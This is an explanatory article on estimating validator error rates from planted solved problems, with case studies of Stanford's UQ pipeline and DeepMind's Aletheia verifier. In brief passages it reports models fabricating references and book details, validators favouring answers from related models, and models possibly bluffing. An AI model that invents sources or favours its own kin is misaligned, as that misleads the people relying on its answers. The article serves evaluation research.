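# Why validator accuracy on planted solved problems may not transfer to open problems

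## How solved problems are used to estimate a validator's error rates

A validator is a model, or a pipeline of several model calls, that reads a problem and a candidate answer and accepts or rejects the answer without seeing an answer key. Researchers use validators when there are more candidate answers than experts can check. A language model can attempt hundreds of open problems in a day, while a specialist may need hours or weeks to check a single attempt, so the specialists read only the answers the validator accepts. An open problem here is one to which the testers know no solution when they run the validator.

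How much to trust the answers a validator accepts depends on how often it errs. Nobody can measure that directly on open problems, because the correct answers needed to check its verdicts are unknown. Specialists could judge every answer themselves, but that would take the time the validator is meant to save. If they judge only the accepted answers, they learn how many of those are wrong but miss any correct answers the validator rejected.

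To estimate a validator's error rates, testers commonly use solved problems. A planted item is a problem whose answer the testers know and which they give to the validator as a stand-in for an open one. Testers can collect these items in a separate surrogate set, as *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did for Stanford's validators for unanswered Stack Exchange questions, or mix them in with the open problems and run everything as one batch. Mixing keeps the prompts, settings and model version the same for both, but it doesn't make the problems themselves more alike.

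A validator judges answers, so testers need both correct and wrong answers to the solved problems to estimate how often it accepts each kind. They can have models attempt the planted problems and sort the attempts with the answer key, or they can deliberately introduce errors into a correct solution. The choice can affect the estimated error rates because a validator may catch crude mistakes but miss subtle ones.

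### The rates and the formulas

Two rates describe the validator. The true-positive rate, t, is the share of correct answers that it accepts (recall in machine learning, sensitivity in medicine). The false-positive rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Medical papers usually report 1 − f, called specificity. For a batch of answers, the base rate, b, is the share of all candidate answers that are correct, and the pass rate, r, is the share that the validator accepts. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, matters most to whoever has to read them.

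These quantities hang together in a simple way. Take N candidate answers. Of these, b·N are correct, and the validator accepts a share t of them. The remaining (1 − b)·N are wrong, and it accepts a share f of those. Adding the accepted answers and dividing by N gives the pass rate:

r = b·t + (1 − b)·f

Precision is the correct part of that sum divided by the whole:

precision = b·t / r

A tester with a batch of open problems can read r straight off the output. The unknown is b, and b is usually what people want to know, since with one candidate answer per problem it equals the share of problems that the model solved. Rewriting the first formula as r = f + b·(t − f) and solving for b gives the corrected estimate:

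b = (r − f) / (t − f)

Epidemiologists use this correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the raw frequency of positive tests is a poor estimate of prevalence and how to adjust it.

The raw figure misleads because a validator with f = 0.10 passes about a tenth of a batch even when every answer in it is wrong. The correction subtracts f and then divides by t − f, the difference between how often the validator accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. If t equals f, the formula divides by zero, and the verdicts carry no information about correctness. If t − f is small, the division magnifies any error in r or f.

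Even a perfectly representative set of planted items gives only a rough estimate of f. If the validator accepts 5 of 50 wrong answers, the estimate of f is 0.10, with a standard error of about four percentage points. When t is 0.80 and correct answers are rare, an error of that size in f moves the estimate of b by about six points, so the testers would struggle to tell a model that solved 2% of the problems from one that solved 8%. Planting more items shrinks this error but does not help if the validator behaves differently on open problems.

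### The transfer assumption

The corrected estimate uses r from the open problems and t and f from the planted ones. This is valid only under the transfer assumption, that the true-positive and false-positive rates are the same on both sets of problems.

The base rate in the planted set need not match the one among open problems, because testers choose how many correct and how many wrong answers to plant. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a set of course notes on medical tests, likewise says that studies that sample sick and healthy people separately give no information about how probable the disease is, before or after the test. Precision on planted items also depends on the testers' choice, so it is a poor figure to quote for open problems even when the validator's error rates are the same on both.

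In an invented example, a validator accepts 80% of correct planted answers and 10% of wrong ones, and half of the planted answers are correct. Its precision on them is 0.40/0.45, or 89%. The testers then run it on 1,000 open problems with one answer each, and 20 of those answers are correct. If both acceptance rates hold, the validator accepts 16 of the 20 correct answers and 98 of the 980 wrong ones, so its precision drops to 16/114, or 14%. The drop comes entirely from the smaller share of correct answers, which is 2% on the open problems and 50% on the planted ones.

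A change in base rate like this one means someone has to read 114 accepted answers to find 16 correct ones, but it does not distort the corrected estimate. The correction gives (0.114 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.02, which is the true share of correct answers.

Suppose the validator's error rates also change on the open problems, so that it accepts 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. It then passes 208 answers, of which 12 are correct and 196 are wrong, so precision is 6%. An analyst who sees the 20.8% pass rate and still uses the rates from the planted problems computes (0.208 − 0.10)/0.70 = 0.154 and reports that the model solved about 15% of the problems, when it actually solved 2%. The analyst would also expect about 123 of the 208 passed answers to be correct, instead of 12.

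| | t | f | Base rate | Pass rate | Precision | Corrected estimate of b, using planted rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted items | 0.80 | 0.10 | 50% | 45% | 89% | 50% |
| Open problems, same rates | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2% | 11.4% | 14% | 2% |
| Open problems, changed rates | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2% | 20.8% | 6% | 15% |

The last row is a case of spectrum shift, a difference in the mix of problems and answers between planted and open items that changes t and f themselves. Further arithmetic on the pass rate cannot correct for this, because the pass rate would rise whether the model had solved more problems or the validator had become more lenient.

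A little algebra locates the damage. Write t′ and f′ for the validator's actual rates on open problems. Substituting r = b·t′ + (1 − b)·f′ into the corrected estimate and subtracting the true b leaves an error of

[b·(t′ − t) + (1 − b)·(f′ − f)] / (t − f)

In the example, the fall in t contributes about −0.6 percentage points to the error and the rise in f contributes +14. So when correct answers are rare, an accurate estimate of how many problems a model solved depends almost entirely on whether f transfers. Precision depends on the ratio of the two rates, because the odds that an accepted answer is correct equal b/(1 − b) multiplied by t/f. This ratio, called the positive likelihood ratio in medicine, falls from 8 to 3 in the example.

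### Earlier versions in software and medicine

Software engineers were planting known errors in programs half a century ago to estimate how many other errors the programs contained. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, credits the suggestion to internal memoranda by H. D. Mills. The method comes from wildlife biology, where researchers catch and tag some animals, release them, and infer the size of the population from the share of tagged animals in a second catch. In the software version, testers insert 20 errors into a program, and a debugger who does not know which errors were seeded finds 25, including 6 of the seeded ones. Since 6 is 30% of the seeded errors, the testers suppose that 25 is about 30% of all the errors. That gives a total of 83, or 63 without the seeded errors. In the report's example,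 the program actually had 80 errors before seeding. The estimate would have been exactly right if 5 of the 25 errors found had been seeded instead of 6, so with counts this small, a difference of one can change the estimate considerably.

Error seeding is simpler than testing a validator, because it treats everything the debugger finds as a real error and so has no counterpart to the false-positive rate. Its own transfer assumption is that seeded errors are as easy to find as the original ones. The 1977 report makes the "rash assumption" that the process basically works, but describes how the estimate can be wrong in either direction. If some errors resist discovery by anybody, the estimate covers only the easier ones and is too low. In a variant with two debuggers, the first one's finds serve as the tags. If the two use different techniques, they may find few errors in common, and the estimate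 is then too high.

One remedy in the report is to sort errors into categories of difficulty and account for the differences between them. This remedy fails for open problems, where it is needed, because the category "problems that nobody has solved" contains no planted items by definition. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a later textbook chapter, raises a related concern about the faults that testers insert. Seeded faults are in practice small changes to a program's text, such as replacing < with <=, whereas a mistake in the programmer's logic can produce much more complex differences. The chapter calls the assumptions behind estimates of remaining faults "troubling", but still favors such an estimate over a guess.

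The word "spectrum" comes from medicine. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why many diagnostic tests were introduced with optimism but later proved valueless. They found that some studies of such tests covered too narrow a range of diseased and healthy patients. In others, the people who interpreted the test and the people who established the true diagnosis did not work independently. Either fault can make a test look better than it is. The second could plausibly occur here too, if a tester settles the label of a borderline planted answer after reading the validator's verdict on it.

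Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* why a narrow range distorts the figures. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and tests err mostly on people close to the cut-off, so a study that compares the plainly ill with the plainly well will record fewer errors than one with many borderline patients. In the paper's simulations of both kinds of population, 20% of people had the disease. Sensitivity and specificity were 85% and 95% when people's values formed a single cluster, and 98% and 99% when the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups.

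They also give a hypothetical case in which a doctor reads two studies of the same test for bacterial infection. One compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic, and estimated sensitivity and specificity at 97% each. The other tested the general population and estimated them at 72% and 92%. About 10% of the doctor's own patients have the infection. For them, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection if the doctor uses the rates from the hospital study, but 50% if the doctor uses those from the general population. The base rate is 10% in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from the choice of people in the studies.

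Measured differences can also be large. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 3.8 in people with systolic blood pressure above 140 and 17.0 in people with lower readings. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant link between how common a disease was and the sensitivity or specificity of the test for it. Spectrum effects are therefore common but not universal, which is a reason to measure them rather than assume them.

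A mathematical answer is either right or wrong, but answers lie on a continuum of how hard they are to judge, and this affects how often a validator errs. A short calculation with an arithmetic slip and a forty-page proof with a false lemma on page 31 are equally wrong, yet no one would expect a validator to catch them equally often. A planted set made of textbook problems, with clean solutions and obvious blunders, resembles the study with the orthopaedic controls.

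In medicine, the advice for avoiding this problem is to evaluate a test on the population in which doctors will use it or, if that can't be done, on the most similar population available. Somebody who must plant solved problems can only do the second, by choosing solved problems that are as similar as possible to the open ones.

### How planted items may differ from open problems

The most obvious concern is that planted problems may be easier than open ones, since someone has already solved them. When a validator can solve a problem itself, it can compare its result with the candidate's. Otherwise it has to follow the candidate's argument step by step, which is a different and quite possibly harder task.

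Planted items are also likely to be more familiar to the validator than open problems. If a solution appeared in print or online before the validator's training ended, the training data may contain it, and the validator may be comparing answers with a solution it remembers. Its error rates would then partly measure memory. An open problem has no known solution to remember, although it may have a long record of failed attempts.

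Some planted problems may also be recognizable as tests because their wording, source or format differs from that of the open problems around them. A model that detects the difference may judge them more carefully or by another standard. A validator may remember a theorem without treating the question as a test, and it may treat a problem it has never seen as a test because it looks like an exam question.

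It is reasonable to guess that t is lower on open problems than on planted ones, but f could be higher or lower. A validator that cannot follow an argument may accept a fluent wrong proof, which raises f, or it may reject everything it cannot confirm, which lowers both t and f. If it recognizes a famous unsolved problem, it may reject any claimed solution without checking it, and be right nearly every time for a poor reason. The kind of wrong answer also matters, since f will tend to rise if models make subtler mistakes on open problems than the planted set contains, and to fall if they mostly produce nonsense. Medicine gives no general rule either. In the simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues in which a disease becomes rarer as the whole population moves away from the cut-off, sensitivity falls while specificity rises, which corresponds to a drop in both t and f.

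The direction therefore has to be found separately in each case, and it affects what an analyst will notice. In the invented example with 20 correct answers in 1,000, if t falls to 0.60 as before but f also falls, from 0.10 to 0.05, the validator passes 12 correct answers and 49 wrong ones. Precision is about 20%, which is better than the 14% expected from the planted rates. The corrected estimate, however, is (0.061 − 0.10)/0.70, or about −6%, which is impossible for a share of solved problems. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator built on the same correction, carries a warning that an estimate below zero or above one is inconsistent with the sensitivity and specificity entered. When f rises, there may be no such sign of error. The 15% in the earlier example is a possible share of solved problems, so an analyst could discover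 that it is wrong only by getting some of the open answers checked.

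## Stanford's validators for unanswered Stack Exchange questions

Nie and colleagues released UQ, short for "unsolved questions", in August 2025. People did check some of the answers that its validator accepted on open questions. The project's models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, but the problem with the test would be the same for any model.

### The questions and the pipeline

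Nie and colleagues began with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites on Stack Exchange, a network of websites where users answer each other's questions. They kept those that were at least two years old, had plenty of views and votes, and had received no answer at all, which left 33,916. OpenAI's GPT-4o then attempted each question, and a second model, o4-mini, assessed the question together with the attempt. They kept a question only if o4-mini estimated at most a 40% chance that the attempt was correct and at most a 70% chance that an expert could solve the question. That left 7,685, from which people chose the final 500.

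Of these, 349 come from three sites for mathematics and theoretical computer science. One is whether every ring of integers sits inside another with a particularly simple kind of basis. Another 35 come from the science fiction site, where users often describe a half-remembered story and ask for its title. "Open" therefore means something weaker here than in mathematics, since somebody may know the title. Nie and colleagues concede that some questions may lack an answer only because few people paid attention to them.

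The main validator runs o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, in three turns. The first turn is a relevance check called cycle consistency. A model guesses the question from the candidate answer alone, and o3 compares this guess with the real question to judge whether the answer addresses it. In the second turn, o3 looks for factual errors and faulty logic. In the third, it works out at least a partial solution of its own, compares the candidate answer with it, and decides whether the answer is correct and complete. Under the instructions for this turn, o3 should reject partial answers and answers that merely state that the problem is open.

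Within each turn, o3 gives a verdict and the pipeline prompts it twice to reconsider. The answer moves on only if all three verdicts are favorable, so an accepted answer has received nine favorable verdicts in a row.

The pipeline can find real mistakes. In one case, o3 wrote a long proof about functionals on a metric space, and the pipeline, also running on o3, rejected it at the second turn. One step assumed that functions vanishing outside a compact set can uniformly approximate any bounded continuous function. The pipeline gave the constant function 1 on the real line as a counterexample, and a human reviewer agreed with the rejection.

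### Error rates on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains very hard questions from specialists in many fields, all either multiple-choice or with a short answer that is easy to verify. Nie and colleagues dropped the multiple-choice questions and drew 500 of the rest as their surrogate set. OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet each answered 100 questions, and the validators judged the 500 answers.

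For the three-turn o3 pipeline, the paper reports an accuracy of 81.65%, a precision of 30.99% and a recall of 34.38%. It doesn't report the false-positive rate, f, but we can calculate it from whole-number counts that reproduce all three percentages. The recall corresponds to 22 of 64 correct answers, and the precision to 22 of 71 accepted answers. The accuracy then implies 496 verdicts in total, so four of the 500 are apparently missing. On these counts, the pipeline accepted 49 of 432 wrong answers, so f is about 11.3%. The same calculation works for other validators in the paper.

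| Validator | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | t | f | Precision | t/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one plain prompt | 59 of 65 | 386 of 435 | 91% | 89% | 13% | 1.0 |
| o3, one plain prompt | 51 of 65 | 195 of 434 | 78% | 45% | 21% | 1.7 |
| o3, three-turn pipeline | 22 of 64 | 49 of 432 | 34% | 11% | 31% | 3.0 |
| Pipelines on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both must accept | 16 of 65 | 24 of 435 | 25% | 5.5% | 40% | 4.5 |

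Claude with a plain prompt accepted nearly everything, so its verdicts gave almost no information about which answers were correct. The pipeline did much better but rejected two thirds of the correct answers. Requiring two models to agree gave the best precision in the paper, 40%, so three of every five accepted answers were still wrong. More checking did not reliably help. Raising the number of iterations in the o3 pipeline from three to five reduced the wrong answers it accepted only from 49 to 45, while the correct ones fell from 22 to 16.

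Accuracy is misleading on a set like this because only about 13% of the answers were correct. A validator that rejected everything would score about 87%, higher than any validator in the paper.

### The argument that the rates transfer

Nie and colleagues argue that results on the exam carry over to unsolved questions. Their first reason is that expert checking is expensive, so solved questions are the evidence a research group can afford. They also chose solved questions that resemble the open ones. Both sets are hard and cover many subjects, and removing the exam's multiple-choice questions made them more alike, since UQ has none. The low precision is partly a result of this resemblance, because models get few very hard questions right and a validator then has few correct answers to accept.

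A further argument is based on the "generator-validator gap". On the exam questions, o3 answered about 20% correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. Accuracy at judging also rose faster than accuracy at answering from o3-mini to o4-mini to o3. If judging is easier than solving, a model may be able to judge answers to open questions that it cannot solve itself.

The last part of the case is an experiment on 30 Stack Exchange questions that met the criteria for UQ but had known answers, for instance because the asker had accepted one. The testers ran the validators on these questions with the same models and prompts, without further tuning. Accuracy followed much the same pattern as on the exam, and the gap between judging and answering reappeared. They describe this as "confirming meaningful transfer", though they also say that surrogate data may not match the open questions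 perfectly.

The generator-validator gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Random guessing is almost never right on a short-answer question, but it is right half the time when judging whether an answer is correct. If 20% of the answers are correct, rejecting all of them gives an accuracy of 80%, so an accuracy of 65% doesn't show that judging is easier than answering. The table has better evidence that o3 can judge answers, since even with a plain prompt it accepted 78% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones.

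A more basic limitation of the experiment with the 30 questions is that it compares one solved set with another. Moving from the exam to Stack Exchange changes the source, the style and the typical length of an answer. The test was worth doing, because if the validators had behaved very differently after that change, there would have been little reason to trust them on UQ. But it does not test the change that matters most, from questions people have answered to questions nobody has. An accepted answer on a public website may also have been in the validator's training data.

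Thirty questions would leave wide margins of error in any case. With one answer per question and 24 correct verdicts, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 63% to 90%. The interval for f is more worrying. Suppose 26 of the 30 answers are wrong and the validator accepts three of them. The estimate is then 11.5%, close to the figure from the exam, but the interval runs from 4% to 29%. Having several models answer each question would narrow this interval somewhat, but less than the larger number of answers suggests, because answers to the same question tend to share its difficulties. With one answer per question, t would have to be estimated from only about four correct answers. The 30 questions also helped guide the validators' design, so they were not an entirely fresh test.

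### A negative number of solved questions

The pass rates on UQ provide a better test of transfer, although Nie and colleagues do not use them this way. They had eight models answer all 500 open questions and ran the three-turn o3 pipeline on the answers. Four of those models were also in the exam test. The pipeline accepted 100 of these four models' 2,000 answers (5.0%): 44 from o3, 25 each from o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 6 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

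If the four models had solved none of the questions, a validator with f at 11.3% would still have accepted about 227 of those answers. The corrected estimate of the solved share is

b = (0.050 − 0.113) / (0.344 − 0.113) = −0.28

so the models solved minus 28% of the questions. The rates from the exam cannot both hold on UQ. Provided the validator accepts correct answers at least as often as wrong ones, its pass rate cannot be lower than f, so f on these answers must be 5% or less.

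Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a 95% interval for f on the exam runs from about 9% to 15%, well above the pass rate on UQ. The testers also used the same settings to generate answers in both tests, including high reasoning effort for o4-mini. The exam sample did contain answers from o3-mini, a weaker model that was not in the test on open questions. But for the other four models to have had an f of 5% on the exam, o3-mini would have had to supply about 32 of the 49 wrong answers that passed. That would be odd, since the paper reports that the pipeline largely removed the tendency to overrate particular models.

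### Wrong answer keys in the exam

Errors in the exam's answer key could explain part of the discrepancy. If the key is wrong and a model answers correctly, the testers label its answer wrong, and a validator that accepts it gets a false positive. A model may also repeat the key's mistake, in which case a validator that rejects its answer seems to have missed a correct one. Wrong keys therefore raise the measured f and lower the measured t, which makes the validator seem less discriminating than it is and shrinks the difference t − f that the correction divides by.

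Humanity's Last Exam contains wrong answer keys. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for reading scientific literature, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the exam's biology and chemistry questions against published research. *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, an article in The Decoder, reports that FutureHouse found incorrect or misleading answers to about 29% of them. The article adds that the experts who originally reviewed the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answers fully. The exam's organizers later ran their own checks and put the error rate at 18%. Scale AI, one of the two organizations behind the exam, had already offered rewards to people who reported major errors. Testers should expect some errors of this kind in any set they select for being hard for models, because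 a wrong key causes a model's correct answer to be marked wrong, which makes the question look hard.

Bad answer keys probably explain only part of the gap. Applying the 29% to every subject, a generous assumption, gives about 144 bad keys among the 496 questions. On the other 352, the models matched the key 64 times, or 18%. If they did equally well on the questions with bad keys, about 26 of their correct answers were marked wrong. The pipeline would accept about nine of those, and removing all 26 from the set of wrong answers lowers f from 11.3% to roughly 10%. For bad keys alone to bring f down to 5%, at least 29 of the 49 supposedly wrong answers that the pipeline accepted would have to be correct.

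That is improbable but not absurd, because an answer that passes nine verdicts and still disagrees with the key is a natural place to look for an error in the key. Settling the question would also take little work, since specialists would need to recheck only 49 answers, not the whole exam.

### Why f may be lower on the open questions

A likelier reason for the low f on UQ is that wrong answers to its questions are easier to reject. A model that cannot solve a short-answer exam question still gives a definite answer, often with a plausible derivation. The same model may respond to an open MathOverflow question with a partial result, a survey of approaches or a statement that the problem is unsolved. The validator is instructed to reject all of these, and it can often do so without being able to solve the problem.

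The stages at which answers failed point the same way. The weaker answer models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed more often at the first turn, which tests little more than whether the answer addresses the question. An f of 5% that depends on such answers does not show that o3 is good at finding a subtle mistake in a proof. (How far a judge's own ability to solve a problem matters is the subject of a later section.)

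A small check also gives some direct evidence that f is low. Reviewers judged answers from four models to 25 questions in UQ, 20 of them mathematical. The pipeline accepted 3 of the 100 answers and the reviewers judged one correct, all of them from Gemini. The reviewers and the pipeline agreed on 23 of Gemini's 25 answers and on all the others, so the answer judged correct must be one of the three that the pipeline accepted. The pipeline therefore accepted 2 of 99 wrong answers, an f of 2%, with a 95% interval that reaches only about 7% if the answers count as independent. This is again below the rate on the exam.

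Nie and colleagues present this check as a sign that human and validator verdicts largely align, with agreement between 92% and 100% depending on the answer model. High agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when nearly every answer is wrong. A validator that rejected everything would have agreed with the reviewers on 99 of the 100 answers, one more than the pipeline did. The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement. Kappa is 0.468 for Gemini, conventionally "moderate", and undefined for the other three models because the reviewers and the pipeline both rejected every answer. With only one correct answer in the sample, we can learn almost nothing about t from this check.

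Reviewers also rated the validator's written reasoning and found it accurate for 76% of Gemini's answers. Their verdicts agreed with the validator's on 92%, so in at least four of the 25 cases the validator reached the same verdict through faulty reasoning. If the reviewers read that reasoning before deciding, their verdicts were not independent of the validator's. Ransohoff and Feinstein found the same fault in studies of medical tests.

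### Human verdicts on the accepted answers

Most of the accepted answers that people checked were wrong, even though a lower f should make accepted answers more reliable. Across all eight models, the pipeline accepted at least one answer to 144 of the 500 questions. Nie and colleagues asked specialists and the original posters to check the accepted answers. By September 2025 they had verdicts on 91 questions, and 10 of those (11%) had a correct answer, compared with a precision of 31% on the exam.

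The 11% is not an estimate for all 144 questions, because the 91 checked ones were not picked at random. According to the paper, the checked answers lean toward wrong ones, since it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. The share of questions with a correct answer could be anywhere from 7% (10 of 144), if none of the 53 unchecked questions has one, to 44% (63 of 144), if all of them do. That range includes 31%, so the human checks do not strictly prove that precision fell. But to reach 31%, about 35 of the 53 unchecked questions would need a correct answer, a rate of 65% against 11% among the checked ones. Correct answers would have to be extremely hard to confirm to produce a difference that large.

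Precision has probably fallen even though f has fallen too, because the base rate is so much lower. The pipeline accepted 100 of the 2,000 answers from the four models that were in both tests. People checked 52 of those 100 and found 6 correct. If the same proportion holds for the rest, about 12 of the 100 are correct and 88 are wrong. If t is also still 34%, the models produced about 35 correct answers, or 1.75% of the total, and f is 88 of the 1,965 wrong answers, or 4.5%.

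In this scenario the validator separates correct from wrong answers better than it did on the exam, since t/f rises from 3.0 to 7.7. But wrong answers outnumber correct ones by 56 to 1 here, compared with about 7 to 1 on the exam. This eightfold increase outweighs the validator's improvement, so precision drops from 31% to 12%.

The 34% for t comes from the exam, and no evidence from UQ supports it. If t were 10%, the same 12 correct accepted answers would imply 120 correct answers in total, most of them rejected. To measure t on UQ, somebody would have to check rejected answers. Perhaps only one or two in a hundred of those are correct, so a specialist could read 100 and find one or none. The number of questions that the models solved is therefore highly uncertain, but the human checks narrow f quite well. At least 46 of the 100 accepted answers were wrong, which puts f for these four models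 between about 2.3% and 5%.

The rates also differ greatly between answer models. In the last column of the table below, the lower end of each range counts only the answers that people found to be wrong, and the upper end also counts every unchecked answer as wrong. Since very few answers are likely to be correct, each range is close to the possible range of f.

| Answer model | Accepted, of 500 | Checked | Correct | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of 500 |
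|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 | 8.4–14.2% |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 | 4.8–8.6% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 | 2.4–4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 | 1.4–4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 0.8–2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.6–1.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.6–1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The false-positive rate evidently depends on more than the validator, since the same pipeline accepted none of GPT-4o's wrong answers and at least 8% of o3-pro's. The exam's f of 11.3% might be right for o3-pro, which did not take part in the exam test. With that f, o3-pro's pass rate of 15% gives a corrected estimate of 16% of questions solved, which looks reasonable. But about 27 of the 75 accepted answers would then have to be correct. People found 4 correct answers among the 46 they checked, so 23 of the other 29 would also have to be correct.

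A validator built on o3 may also overrate answers from o3 and related models. With simple prompts, every model in the study overrated its own answers or those of models from the same company, though the three-turn pipeline largely removed this bias on the exam. On UQ, people judged 7 of 85 accepted answers from OpenAI's models to be correct, against 4 of 21 from other companies' models. The numbers are small and the checks were not random, so this is at most a hint that the bias returned on the open questions. The pipeline accepted more answers from o3 than from Gemini (44 against 25), but people have confirmed more of Gemini's (three against one). Nie and colleagues had already found on the exam that rankings changed erratically with the choice of validator, and they advise against ranking models by pass rate.

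### Invented citations and the meaning of "correct"

Many of the accepted answers failed the human check because they cited references that do not exist. The pipeline runs on o3, a reasoning model that does not search the web, so it cannot look up references. The second-turn instructions also make such errors easy to miss, because they tell o3 to lean toward accepting a statement when it is unsure, unless there is a clear error. A made-up article with a plausible title, a real journal and page numbers contains no error that a model could see without a search.

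The exam could not have exposed the validators' failure to catch invented sources, because its testers mark an answer only by comparing the final result with the key. On UQ, reviewers judged the whole text. One accepted answer from o3-pro described a category-theoretic setting for forcing in computability theory, with a list of references. A reviewer marked it incorrect because one of the listed articles does not appear in the journal volume named, which leaves open whether the mathematics is sound.

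"Correct" meant different things in the two tests, and part of the difference in precision comes from this rather than from the validator. For example, a user wanted to identify a 1970s story in which a man wakes to find that society has collapsed. o3-pro named Wilson Tucker's novel *The Year of the Quiet Sun* but made up details about its length and publication, and reviewers marked the answer incorrect. A person later posted the same title on Stack Exchange, citing the model's answer, and the user accepted it. Under the exam's rules, o3-pro would have received full credit.

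Three answers that said the problem was still open got past a validator instructed to reject such answers. Two were long answers to questions in theoretical computer science. Reviewers marked both incorrect, and one reviewer called an answer "a long winded way of saying 'I don't know.'" Reviewers were more lenient with the third, an answer from o3-pro about an infinite chain of number sets. It also declared the main question open, but it counts among the 10 correct answers, with the label "borderline". The person who had asked the question found it a useful summary, though much of it repeated points from earlier comments.

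Counting the Tucker answer as correct and the number-set answer as incorrect would leave the total at 10 successes. But with so few successes, stricter or more lenient rules throughout could easily change precision among the checked questions by several percentage points.

### Later results

Stanford's *About Unsolved Questions* still listed 10 confirmed solutions by models on a June 2026 copy of the project's website, the same number as in September 2025. It also listed two more models. The pipeline had accepted 88 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5, or 17.6%, the highest rate of any model, and none of the 498 answers from K2-Think, a reasoning model from the university MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi.

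If the exam's error rates applied, GPT-5's pass rate would imply that it solved 27% of the questions, or about 136. The website shows no confirmed solution from GPT-5, but few people may have checked its answers, since the page doesn't give the number of checks per model. If most of its 88 passing answers are wrong, f for GPT-5 is above the 11.3% from the exam. The surrogate rate would then be too low for this stronger model, although it was too high for Gemini and Claude.

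## Google DeepMind's verifier on 700 Erdős problems

The Stanford pipeline checked finished answers and did not return its verdicts to the models that wrote them. Google DeepMind's system uses its validator while writing the answers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran it on 700 mathematical problems that a public database still listed as open. Mathematicians then graded almost every answer it returned, so the precision is much better known here than on UQ.

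### How Aletheia checks its drafts

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which Google DeepMind calls Aletheia. It runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Aletheia writes ordinary mathematical prose, not a formal language that a computer can check. A Generator drafts a solution and a Verifier looks for flaws in it. If the draft fails, a Reviser changes it and the Verifier checks the new version. Aletheia returns the first draft that the Verifier approves, or reports failure if it reaches a preset limit on attempts.

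All three parts call a Gemini model, so the Verifier does not draw on different knowledge. During development, Feng and colleagues observed that a model can spot mistakes it overlooked while writing if it reads the finished text apart from the reasoning that produced it, and the design depends on this. They suggest that training may have encouraged the model to guess or bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may lend misleading support to a wrong conclusion, but they do not try to decide between these explanations.

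### Scores on problems with known solutions

Feng and colleagues tested Aletheia on two sets of solved problems. The first has 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Aletheia answered 29, and human experts scored those answers at 98.3%, or 95.1% over all 30 problems. The 98.3% must include partial credit, since no whole number of correct proofs out of 29 gives that figure. The second set, FutureMath Basic, is a private collection of PhD-level exercises. Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of these, and more than 82% of its answers were correct.

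Both scores measure the whole system, so they depend on how often the Generator finds a proof as well as on how well the Verifier judges it. A strong Generator paired with a Verifier that misses errors could still score highly, because there would be few wrong drafts to accept. The paper's main text does not report separate error rates for the Verifier.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which also introduced the olympiad set, tested models only on judging proofs. Given a problem and a proof, but no reference solution, they placed the proof in one of four categories from correct to incorrect. A related model, the Deep Think model that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, chose the same category as the human graders 50.2% of the time. This figure doesn't convert into t or f, because mistaking an almost correct proof for a correct one counts as a miss. It is still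 a modest result for a model that had solved five of the six problems at the Olympiad.

The PhD-level set allows a crude estimate of f. The estimate counts one answer per problem and assumes that the Verifier rejected a wrong draft for every problem Aletheia left unanswered. At the reported limits of 60% answered and 82% of those correct, 100 problems would produce 49.2 correct answers, 10.8 wrong answers that the Verifier accepted and 40 wrong answers that it rejected. That makes f 10.8/50.8, or about 21%. The olympiad set can't provide a similar estimate because Aletheia produced hardly any wrong answers for the Verifier to accept or reject.

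### The run on the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions scattered through his papers. In 2023, Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, ErdosProblems.com. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia, between 2 and 9 December 2025, on all 700 problems then marked "Open" on the site. The team overlaps with the one behind the Aletheia paper.

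Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct. A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, reviewed these quickly and narrowed them to 27. A smaller group of specialists examined the 27 closely and consulted outside experts about whether the results were new. The final grades separate technically correct answers, whose proofs are valid under some reading of the problem, from meaningfully correct answers, which also solve the problem Erdős intended.

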